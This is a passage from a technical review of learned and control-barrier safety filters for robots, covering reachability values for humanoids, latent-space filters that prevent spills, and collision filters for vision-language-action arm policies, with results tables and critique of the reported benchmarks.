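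$$y = \min\{\, l_t,\; l_{t+1},\; \dots,\; l_{t+n-1},\; b \,\}.$$

Here $b$ is the network's estimate for the state after $n$ steps. The algorithm includes it only with probability $\delta^n$ and otherwise uses the observed margins alone. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the average length, $1/(1-\lambda)$, which is 100 steps for $\lambda = 0.99$. In the older equation, $\gamma$ has to be below 1 for learning to converge and close to 1 for the values to be right. Chen and colleagues use a separate parameter for each requirement. Keeping $\delta$ below 1 ensures convergence, and raising $\lambda$ toward 1 brings the solution closer to the true value.

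They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table gives the share of states leading to a fall or collision that the network wrongly classified as safe:

| Test | One-step discounted method | λ-Reachability, $\lambda = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulation, slopes and stairs | 59.7% | 6.5% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 60.5% | 6.1% |
| Real robot, pushed | 45.2% | 20.3% |
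| Real robot, balls thrown at it | 72.2% | 30.5% |

The improvement is large everywhere, but the simulated result for flat ground is weak evidence about the real robot, where the network missed a fifth of the dangerous states. In the real pushing test, $\lambda = 0.5$ did slightly better, with 18.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy joint sensors make long predictions unreliable. The one-step method may also be capable of better results than it got here, since He and colleagues got a usable value from one-step updates on the Go1.

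λ-Reachability only judges a policy that already exists and doesn't produce a fallback. In the hardware tests, the network evaluated recorded motions and did not control the robot. A motion-capture system tracked the balls, whereas a humanoid in a home would have to find them with its cameras.

Even with a good value function, a humanoid can face safety conditions that no single command satisfies, like the car between a slower car and a tailgater. Each command has to meet many conditions at once, because every hand, elbow and knee must stay clear of the furniture and the robot's own body. Chen's (2026) thesis *Rethinking Robot Safety* presents the Projected Safe Set Algorithm for such cases and reports robust collision avoidance on a real humanoid in cluttered spaces. When the conditions conflict, any command the algorithm returns violates at least one of them. For example, if an elbow has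 to move away from the torso at 0.10 m/s or more but a shelf limits it to 0.05 m/s, a speed of 0.075 m/s misses both conditions by 0.025 m/s. A brief violation may be harmless, but a proof of safety no longer covers it.

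## A robot arm that must not spill: safety filters that work from camera images

In the cases so far, an engineer could write down what counts as failure, usually as a distance or as contact with the ground. Nobody can do this for candy spilling from a bag, though a person can tell from a photo whether it has happened. The state would have to include the position of every piece of candy and the shape of the soft bag, and the dynamics would have to describe how they push against one another.

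*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a latent safety filter from such judgments and uses it to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks up the closed end of the bag, a spill becomes unavoidable before any candy is visible, just as the cart's crash became unavoidable before it touched the wall. The filter finds such states by applying reachability analysis to camera images.

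### From labeled images to a safety value

The team first recorded 1,300 runs with a Franka arm and two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 runs, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled candy in the other 150. The team then hand-labeled the images that showed a spill.

Next, they trained a world model on these runs. Its encoder turns the camera images into a latent state $z$, a compressed description containing about 98,000 numbers. Its transition model predicts the next latent state from the last few latent states and the arm's action.

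A small network, the failure classifier $\ell(z)$, learns to give positive values to safe images and negative values to images of a spill. Its training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\, \delta - \ell(z)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max\big(0,\, \delta + \ell(z)\big),$$

where $N_{\text{safe}}$ and $N_{\text{fail}}$ are the numbers of images of each kind. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, an image of a spill that scores 0.3 adds an error of 0.4, and one that scores −0.2 adds nothing. The constant $\delta$ keeps the network from scoring every image as zero.

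The classifier detects only spills that have already happened. To anticipate spills, a reinforcement learning algorithm learns a safety value $V(z)$ and a fallback policy, using the discounted equation from the previous section with $\ell(z)$ as the margin. It trains entirely inside the world model, so it spills no more real candy.

When the task policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the latent state that would follow. As with the reachability filter for aircraft, the fallback policy takes over if the safety value of that state is at or below a small buffer. The arm's filter used a buffer of 0.3 and ran this check 15 times a second.

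### Which assumptions are now learned

The cart's guarantee assumed that the dynamics model, the sensing, the actuator limits and the failure set were correct. A latent safety filter replaces three of these with components learned from data: a transition model for the dynamics, an encoder for the state measurement, and a classifier for the failure set.

Engineers still set the actuator limits, but the filter has to learn what the robot can do within them. Nakamura and colleagues showed this with a simulated car whose training data contained no right turns. The filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could have saved the car.

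As with the four-legged robots, the safety value and the fallback policy are learned approximations, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal guarantees. Even an exact solution would only ensure that the robot avoids failure as its world model represents it.

### Blocks and candy

The simulated car's reachability problem can be solved on a grid, so the filter could also be compared with a known answer. When its training data covered all turns, the filter classified states almost as well using only images and the car's heading as a learned filter given the car's exact position. Their F1 scores, which combine missed and false detections, were 0.984 and 0.987. From 250 difficult but safe starting states, the image-based filter's fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 cases, and the other filter's policy did so in 246.

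In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so an ordinary collision filter would have been too strict. The baseline SQRL uses the same world model and classifier but learns the risk of a future failure, as in constrained reinforcement learning, and steps in above a chosen risk. Each method had 50 runs:

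| Method | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The task policy's training already included a penalty for knocking over blocks. SQRL's results depended heavily on its threshold. The latent filter did best, but 50 runs are too few to show that it knocks over fewer blocks than SQRL. In one recorded failure, the safety value was already negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, but the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they were lying on the table.

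For the real bag, the team deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations of a person lifting the bag by the closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing fell out. When the bag was open, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle each. A good task policy dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

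The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of regular and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar, but that the transition model had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

### A world model that imagines an escape

A world model can also make a more dangerous error by predicting that an unsafe action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on images of a car that never entered a forbidden region. When they used it to predict what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter trained on such predictions will treat the region as safe.

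Checking whether the predicted image looks familiar doesn't help, because the false prediction looks like the training data. Seo and colleagues therefore judge the step that led to it. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, each as a probability distribution. The networks tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere. The uncertainty of a step is

$$u = H\Big(\frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K p_k\Big) - \frac1K \sum_{k=1}^K H(p_k),$$

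where $p_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $H$ is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict that a block will fall left or right with equal chances, $u$ is zero, because the outcome is random but they agree about it. If half of them are sure it will fall left and half are sure it will fall right, $u$ is large.

The filter then treats ignorance as a kind of failure. Its new margin is

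$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\, \ell(z),\; \kappa\,(\bar u - u) \,\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant and $\bar u$ is a threshold. The margin is negative if the classifier sees a failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold, so the fallback policy learns to avoid both. Conformal prediction sets $\bar u$ from recorded runs that the networks did not train on. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but it gives no limit on how many unfamiliar dangers the filter misses.

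The threshold matters a lot. In one test with the car, the filter recognized 95% of the unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

Seo and colleagues also simulated an arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the task policy alone failed in 41% of runs. Adding an ordinary latent filter reduced this to 30%, and adding the uncertainty-aware filter reduced it to 20%. The uncertainty-aware filter left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the ordinary one, and intervened in 38% of steps, compared with 7%. A version that didn't separate ignorance from randomness failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

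The team also replayed 50 action sequences on a real arm playing Jenga, all of which had originally toppled the tower. The uncertainty-aware filter let the tower fall less often. Seo and colleagues caution that the world model can be wrong even in situations that count as familiar. They also assume that each run starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected enters the camera's view.

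### Hazards the camera cannot show

More data from the same camera may not help if the camera can't detect the hazard. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had an arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C, but an ordinary color image shows little about temperature. A latent filter trained on color images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time.

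Ordinary accuracy can hide this problem. From a single color image, a simple classifier could tell whether the wax was overheated with 87% accuracy, which sounds usable. But most of the images were safe, so a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "safe". Kim and colleagues instead estimated the share of the uncertainty about safety that an image removes,

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)},$$

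where $X$ is the image and $Y$ the safety label. They got 22% for color images and 80% for infrared ones.

The remedy needs the infrared camera only during training. The world model still takes in color images, but it must also predict the infrared images. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but color images don't show the temperature, so it usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

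Camera images can show a failure without giving enough information to predict it. In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The images showed any rice on the table but not what was inside the bottle. For more than half of the motions that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. When the model also used a touch sensor on the finger, this happened only once in 50 trials.

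Kim and colleagues lowered the predicted risk at which the filter steps in, aiming to let through about 12% of spills. To meet that target, the camera-only filter had to step in at a predicted risk of 2%, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. Both filters let the arm spill from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but the camera-only filter blocked harmless motions much more often. When the bottle was empty, it allowed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

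A safety filter can miss a visible hazard if the encoder leaves it out of the latent state. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026) compared a filter that used a latent state from a world model used for planning with one that used a latent state made specifically for safety. When both filters missed the same share of hazards, the one with the safety-specific state generally blocked about half as many safe actions.

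### Showing the robot what to avoid

A classifier trained on spills can't protect anything else, and a new rule normally means training a new filter. *AnySafe* removes this restriction by letting the user supply an image of what the robot must avoid. (A later section covers rules given in words.) Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, replaced the classifier with a measure of similarity to this image. The margin is

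$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big) + c,$$

where $z_c$ is the latent state of the user's image, $P$ is a network that keeps the features that matter for safety, and $c$ is a threshold. The cosine is 1 when the two descriptions match exactly. With $c = 0.8$, a similarity of 0.9 gives a margin of −0.1, which counts as failure. Conformal prediction sets $c$ from pairs of images that people would consider the same failure.

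During training, the algorithm treats randomly chosen images from the recorded data as forbidden, so it learns one value function for many possible rules. In a car simulation with 50 different forbidden images, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) was 94% with the network $P$ and 76% without it. A filter trained for a single rule reached 97%.

Agrawal and colleagues tested *AnySafe* on a real table, where a person steered an arm that swept chocolates with a brush, and an image showed where the chocolates must not end up. In 30 replayed sweeps toward forbidden areas, the chocolates came too close in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. The team also trained three ordinary filters, each for one fixed area. When the forbidden area lay between two of these fixed areas, *AnySafe* reacted but none of the ordinary filters did.

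The method only handles images that the world model saw in training, so it can't accept a photo of an entirely new hazard. It also needs more than a yes-or-no label for each image. For the sweeping task, training $P$ required the positions of the objects in 300 recorded runs.

### Correcting the action instead of replacing it

The original latent filter hands over to a fallback policy that cares only about safety. It may prevent a spill by refusing to lift the bag at all. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced this switch with a rule like that of a control barrier function. Their filter, LatentCBF, looks for the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

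$$Q(z,a) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(Q(z,\pi_{\text{safe}}(z)) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where $Q(z,a)$ is the safety value after action $a$, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy, $\varepsilon$ is the buffer and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the safest action has a value of 0.6. Any action with a value of at least 0.5 is then allowed. If the safest action has a value of only 0.2, the others need at least 0.18, which leaves the task policy much less choice.

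This rule works only if $Q$ gives slightly risky actions lower values than safe ones. The output of a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels jumps at the edge of failure, so nearly all actions get the same high value until the robot is close to failing. (The same kind of jump had caused trouble for the running Go1.) LatentCBF penalizes overly steep changes in the classifier's output, which smooths the jump without extra labels.

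The second problem is that the value function learned mostly from the fallback policy's cautious actions, and its training data rarely included actions the task policy would propose, such as dragging the bag across the table. The team therefore trained it on a mix of both policies' actions. With both changes, the arm picked up the bag without spilling in 80% of runs, compared with 38% for the switching filter. In simulation, the interventions were 45% smoother.

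### A hand that drops fewer objects

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a learned filter on a robot with far more joints, a 16-joint hand that had to turn and shift an object between its fingers, at times with the palm facing down. They trained the filter in an ordinary physics simulator and defined its failure set with a simple formula: the object is more than 30 cm from the hand. It therefore isn't a latent safety filter in the full sense.

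The filter adds a correction $\delta$ to the task policy's action. In training, it earns

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + w\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2/16}$$

at every step until the hand drops the object. An uncorrected step earns 1, and with $w = 0.5$, a correction of 0.5 at every joint still earns 0.89. A drop ends all further reward, so small corrections are worthwhile if they prevent one. Users can change $w$ after training to make the filter more or less cautious.

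The team tested the real hand on 4,800 goals with four objects, 1,200 in each of four setups. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached also fell, from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a depth camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46 and the share of goals reached fell from 71.8% to 66.7%.

Most of the remaining drops with the depth camera involved a wineglass. The filter reduced drops of the other three objects from 37 to 6, but reduced wineglass drops only from 51 to 40. Chuang and colleagues found that the depth policy's estimates of the glass's position were sometimes far off, so poor perception may explain much of the difference.

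They also compared their filter in simulation with a switching filter and with a smooth rule like that of LatentCBF. In tests with a rubber duck, the arm reached 91% of goals with their filter and dropped the duck on 4.5% of goals. With the smooth rule, it reached 82% at a similar drop rate. With the switching filter, it reached 79% and dropped the duck on 8.2%.

### A humanoid that walks around a bin

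*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, a master's thesis by Li (2026), applies latent filters to a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filters change only the robot's commanded walking speed and turning rate, and the manufacturer's controller moves the joints. The filters still switch abruptly to a fallback policy, and the failure set is again defined by a measured distance, here less than 1 m from an obstacle.

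Li placed a bin near the robot's path in ten different arrangements. Without a filter, the robot hit it every time. The filters had learned in simulation, and Li then trained them further on 157 recorded runs of the real robot:

| Sensors used by the filter | Collisions before further training | Collisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 80% | 50% |
| LiDAR (laser distance sensor) | 30% | 10% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 20% | 10% |

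The camera-only filter had done much better in simulation, with collisions in 30% of runs, so its results worsened the most in the move to the real robot. Li also tested versions that used a world model to look one step ahead. After the further training, looking ahead lowered the camera-only collision rate from 50% to 40%, a difference of one run, and did not change the rate for the other two.

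## A robot arm that follows instructions, with a collision filter added

A filter that only has to prevent collisions can measure where the obstacle is and use an ordinary control barrier function, without learning from recordings what failure looks like. *VLSA* presented such a filter, AEGIS, in December 2025. AEGIS works with Physical Intelligence's VLA model π0.5, which doesn't have to be retrained.

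### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

A vision-language model gets an instruction, such as "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and a camera image, and has to name the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector that accepts object names then draws a box around the carton in the image, and two depth cameras turn the pixels in the box into points in space. A cleanup step discards the 20% of points farthest from the center and keeps the largest cluster. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, encloses the robot's hand.

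The barrier is the gap between the two ellipsoids. Imagine a flat sheet held between them, and let $n$ be the direction perpendicular to the sheet, pointing from the hand to the obstacle. In slightly simplified notation,

$$h = n^\top (c_o - c_h) - \lVert Q_h n \rVert - \lVert Q_o n \rVert,$$

where $c_h$ and $c_o$ are the centers of the hand and the obstacle, and the last two terms are how far each ellipsoid extends in direction $n$. If the centers are 20 cm apart in that direction, the hand extends 12 cm and the carton 4 cm, the gap is 4 cm. A positive value for any single $n$ proves that a sheet fits between the ellipsoids, so they can't overlap. AEGIS adjusts $n$ as the hand moves.

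A quadratic program then finds the hand motion that satisfies $\dot h \ge -10h$ and is closest to the policy's. With a gap of 4 cm, the hand may approach at up to 0.4 m/s, and with a gap of 1 cm, at up to 0.1 m/s. Solving it takes 0.356 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle, because the program has only one constraint.

The dynamics model omits inertia, as Kim complains many such filters do. As long as the obstacle doesn't move, standing still is a permitted command in this model, so the program always has a solution.

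### The SafeLIBERO test

The team built SafeLIBERO for the test by placing everyday objects in 16 LIBERO tasks, either next to the target or across the arm's path. The two placements give 32 scenarios, and 50 random arrangements of each make 1,600 episodes. The Long tasks have two parts, such as putting two groceries in a basket. A collision doesn't end the episode, so a robot can hit something and still succeed.

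| Suite | Collision-free, π0.5 alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

On three of the four suites, avoiding collisions also helped the arm complete the task. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid the target.

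All these numbers come from simulation. The team also ran two tasks on a real Franka arm, but shows the results only on video and gives no counts.

### Why a filter with a theorem still collides

With AEGIS, 31% of episodes included a collision, even though the theorem in *VLSA* states that the hand will not hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the vision-language model has named the right obstacle, that the cleanup of the depth points is precise, and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. *VLSA* attributes most of the collisions to failures of these assumptions: a wrong object, a wrong location, or a cleanup that makes the obstacle look smaller than it is. The last problem is partly due to the cleanup method itself, which discards the outermost 20% of points and could easily cut off the neck of a bottle.

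The theorem also covers only collisions between the hand and one named obstacle, so it does not rule out the forearm knocking over the same carton.

Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how much these gaps matter. Agarwal ran a filter based on AEGIS on all 1,600 episodes, with the obstacle's position and shape coming either from the cameras or directly from the simulator. These are the shares of episodes with a collision:

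| Source of the obstacle's position and shape | Only the hand protected | Hand, wrist and forearm protected |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| Simulator (exact) | 21.9% | 14.4% |

Perfect perception lowered the collision rate by about ten percentage points, and protecting more of the arm lowered it by another six to eight. With both changes, the robot still collided in 14.4% of episodes, so I don't accept the claim in *VLSA* that the control logic plays no part.

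Agarwal lists several assumptions that the running system breaks. The robot holds each command for a twentieth of a second, but the theorem assumes continuous correction. The arm's own controller may also move the forearm differently from what the filter predicts. When the quadratic program has no solution, the software sends the policy's original command unfiltered. This is hard to defend because it removes the protection when the filter can find no safe command.

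The benchmark also defines collisions strictly, counting any episode in which the obstacle moves more than 1 mm. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle in 48% of the filtered episodes that counted as collisions, compared with 82% of the unfiltered ones.

### Positions the policy never saw in training

On the Long suite, AEGIS more than tripled the share of collision-free episodes but lowered task success by eight percentage points. *VLSA* explains that the filter can lift the hand higher than it was in nearly all the training data. At that height, the policy may behave erratically and never return to its task. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that both halves of a Long task require such an intervention, so this problem can arise twice. It proposes planning a route around the obstacles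 before the arm starts to move.

The size of the effect is unclear. When the robot could move its hand but not rotate it, success on the Long suite rose from 35.8% to 43.8% with AEGIS. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) re-ran the full version with somewhat different success criteria and also found a rise, from 39.5% to 45.0%, though the margins of error overlap. Success with AEGIS was between 43% and 47% each time, while the unfiltered policy's success varied more. The filter prevents some failures caused by collisions but causes others by putting the robot in unfamiliar positions, and the balance seems to depend on the setup.

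*Intervention-Robust VLA* tries to fix the training data. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of states in the original demonstrations, $p_S$ the distribution of states the robot visits with the filter on, and $p_\nu$ the distribution in a more varied set of demonstrations. If a fraction $\beta$ of the data comes from the varied set, then

$$TV\big((1-\beta)p_0 + \beta p_\nu,\; p_S\big) \le (1-\beta)\,TV(p_0,p_S) + \beta\,TV(p_\nu,p_S),$$

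where $TV$ measures the difference between two distributions, from 0 for identical ones to 2 for ones that don't overlap. If the original demonstrations differ from filtered operation by 1.6 and the varied ones by 1.0, an equal mix differs by at most 1.3. This is close to self-evident, and it treats $p_S$ as fixed, although a retrained policy will visit different states.

The experiments are more convincing. On a real Franka arm, the team recorded demonstrations without obstacles, along curved paths and paths shifted to the left or right. In a second version, demonstrators guided the arm over or around an obstacle. The total number of demonstrations stayed the same. The rate of safe success rose from 0% for the nominal policies to up to 90%.

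*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) changes the filter instead. A series of individually safe corrections may not get the arm past an obstacle, so this filter guides the arm along a route and back to its task. On SafeLIBERO, the route guidance raised the safe success rate only slightly, from 47.2% to 49.7%.

### Protecting the whole arm and what it holds

Agarwal's filter puts five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm, and each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the quadratic program. AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start, whereas Agarwal's filter follows a moving obstacle by tracking points in the camera image and shifting the obstacle's ellipsoid every five commands. Across six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, the collision rate was 65.6% without a filter, 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with Agarwal's filter.

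Agarwal also tested the filter on a small real arm, the SO-101, while a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

Even a fully protected arm can sweep a bottle it is holding into a glass. Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, therefore count an object as part of the robot once the gripper has closed on it. They combine the clearances $h_b$ of all protected parts into one smooth function,

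$$H = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_b e^{-\beta h_b},$$

which is never larger than the smallest clearance. With $\beta = 100$ per meter and two parts at 3 and 5 cm from an obstacle, $H$ is 2.9 cm. In simulation, 97.4% of SafeLIBERO episodes were free of collisions with any object outside the task. The proof doesn't cover the moment of grasping, however. If the bottle is already too close to its neighbor when it becomes part of the robot, the state turns from safe to unsafe without any movement.

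Wilkinson and colleagues do without ellipsoids. Their filter marks which cells of a three-dimensional grid are occupied, using depth sensors, and solves Poisson's equation in the free space between them:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \;\text{ with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \;\text{ on every obstacle surface.}$$

The same equation gives the steady temperature in a heated room whose walls are kept at zero degrees, and that temperature is positive everywhere inside. In one dimension, with $f = -2$ and walls 0.4 m apart, the solution is $h = x(0.4 - x)$, which is zero at both walls and 0.04 in the middle. The method gives a smooth barrier for obstacles of any shape. The filter enforces this barrier at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object, and thickens the obstacles to allow for the spaces between these points.

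A 1 cm grid over the whole workspace took 262 milliseconds per update, too slow for moving obstacles. Combining a 3 cm grid with a 1 cm grid only around the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

In simulation, the filter kept 91.2% of episodes collision-free, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS in the same test. Most of the gain came from protecting the held object. Without that protection, the figure was 76.7%. But task success was 55.5%, compared with 68.1% for AEGIS. In some failures, the filter had pushed the policy off its path, and the policy then reached for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

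On a real Franka arm, the filter let the robot finish two pick-and-place tasks in a row while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. Wilkinson and colleagues report no success rate for the hardware test, and they note that an obstacle can move too fast for the sensors or the arm to keep up.

### Reading the target from the model's attention

A collision filter must identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets this information from the VLA model itself. The model contains many attention heads, which weigh how much each part of the input matters. In π0.5, one head reliably concentrates on the object the hand is moving toward. The filter adds up this head's attention to each object over the last few steps, adjusts for the object's size in the image, and exempts the object with the highest score. If no object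 scores clearly highest, the filter treats everything as an obstacle.

Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the filter can update the target with every command. Park and colleagues compared it in simulation with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. When the obstacles moved, the filter with the fixed position had collisions in 71% of episodes on average, and the attention-based one in 27%. With stationary obstacles, the rates were 21% and 27%. Both filters protected only the hand, and there were no hardware tests.

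Filters are attractive because they are independent of the policy, and this method gives up some of that independence. If the policy mistakes a wineglass for the cup it should pick up, the filter may also exempt the wineglass from collision avoidance.

### Correcting the motion while the model generates it

π0.5 produces ten actions at a time by flow matching: it starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion in ten steps. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the barrier between these steps. They predict where the hand would be after each of the ten actions and make the smallest change to the motion that satisfies

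$$B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 10,$$

where $B_j$ is the clearance after action $j$, less a 1 cm margin. With their value of $\gamma = 0.9$, each action may use up at most 90% of the remaining clearance. The model then refines the corrected motion further, so the other actions can adapt to the detour. The hand also starts to turn away earlier than with AEGIS, which considers only the next action.

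In simulation, 82.8% of episodes were collision-free and 81.6% succeeded. On the Long suite, success was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS without hand rotation. This is the most promising result on distribution shift, but the comparison is uneven. The new method got the obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS located them with cameras. The new method also seems to have had more time, since its episodes on one Object task lasted 484 steps on average, while *VLSA* stopped such episodes after 300.

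English and colleagues don't report safe success. For the other filters, the results with stationary obstacles are as follows, averaged over the suites:

| Filter | Collision-free | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, re-run by Agarwal | 69.3% | 49.8% |
| AEGIS, re-run by Wilkinson and colleagues | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Agarwal | 73.0% | 51.7% |
| Park and colleagues | 72.6% | 56.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 91.2% | 52.1% |
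| Zhen and colleagues | 97.4% | 59.4% |

The teams counted collisions differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But the collision-free share ranges from 69% to 97%, while safe success stays between 50% and 59%. In many of the episodes where a better filter prevented a collision, the arm evidently still didn't finish the task.

### A safe action space, tested on air hockey

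ATACOM, a method from safe reinforcement learning, changes the meaning of the policy's actions so that every action it can choose is safe. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, added it to general-purpose robot policies. The robot receives

$$a_{\text{safe}} = a_{\text{drift}}(s) + a_{\text{err}}(s) + B(s)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the policy's action in state $s$. The matrix $B(s)$ reshapes the action so that the robot moves only in directions the constraints allow. Just above a table, for example, it would suppress downward motion and leave sideways motion largely alone. The first term compensates for changes that the action doesn't cause, and the second brings the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it past a limit. The method requires a model of the robot's motion and a formula for every constraint.

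Air hockey is a hard test because the arm has to move fast and close to the table. A Kuka arm had to hit a puck into the goal while keeping its mallet on the table surface, the rest of the arm off it, and its joints within their limits. The policy, Octo, had learned from demonstrations that respected these constraints, but it still violated them heavily. With ATACOM added, the policy had no violations in 500 simulated episodes at any stage of training, and it scored about as often as before. The team then ran the safe policy on the real arm. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), the team's earlier paper, reports that policies from several training stages were tested on the physical system, also without violations.

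The team also used ATACOM with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a real Franka arm that put fruit and balls into a box. All runs with the safety layer were safe, whereas the policy alone often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. Average success was similar with and without the layer. It fell on the hardest task, which had up to three obstacles, and rose on the easiest because the arm no longer bumped into the table just before grasping. But the team drew the boxes around the obstacles by hand, so these tests avoided the perception errors that cause many of AEGIS's collisions.

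## A filter told in words what to avoid

In AEGIS, a vision-language model picks the object that the arm must not hit, and *AnySafe* accepts a picture of what to avoid. Most people would rather say "keep the cup away from the laptop", but a safety filter can't use that sentence until somebody or something has worked out which object is the laptop, where it is and how many centimeters count as "away from".

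Engineers can translate the sentence into a formula for an ordinary filter, or train one filter that takes the sentence as an input alongside the camera images.

### From a laptop to a formula

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the cup and the laptop as its main example. Its system for a robot arm doesn't need a person to state the rule. Cameras supply a 3D map of labeled objects. A language model receives the names of the held object and each object in the scene, and chooses its answers from fixed lists. For a cup of water and a laptop, it returns the pair (laptop, above), "caution" and "constrained rotation". If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead, it is allowed to pass over the laptop.

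Each answer changes a different part of a control barrier function filter. For "above", the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth, rounded box around both. In its simplest form, the barrier is

$$h = \left(\frac{x}{a_x}\right)^{n} + \left(\frac{y}{a_y}\right)^{n} + \left(\frac{z}{a_z}\right)^{n} - 1,$$

where $x$, $y$ and $z$ give the hand's position relative to the center of the box, the constants $a$ are half the box's width, depth and height, and a larger even number $n$ makes the corners sharper. Take $n = 10$, a half-width of 18 cm and a hand level with the center. At 20 cm to the side, $h$ is 1.9, and at 17 cm it is −0.44. "Caution" makes the function $\alpha$ shallower, so the hand has to approach more slowly, and "constrained rotation" limits how far the cup may tilt.

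The barrier checks only the hand's position, so a wide tray could still stick out over the laptop. The filter also leaves out inertia, as AEGIS does.

### A new rule while the robot is driving

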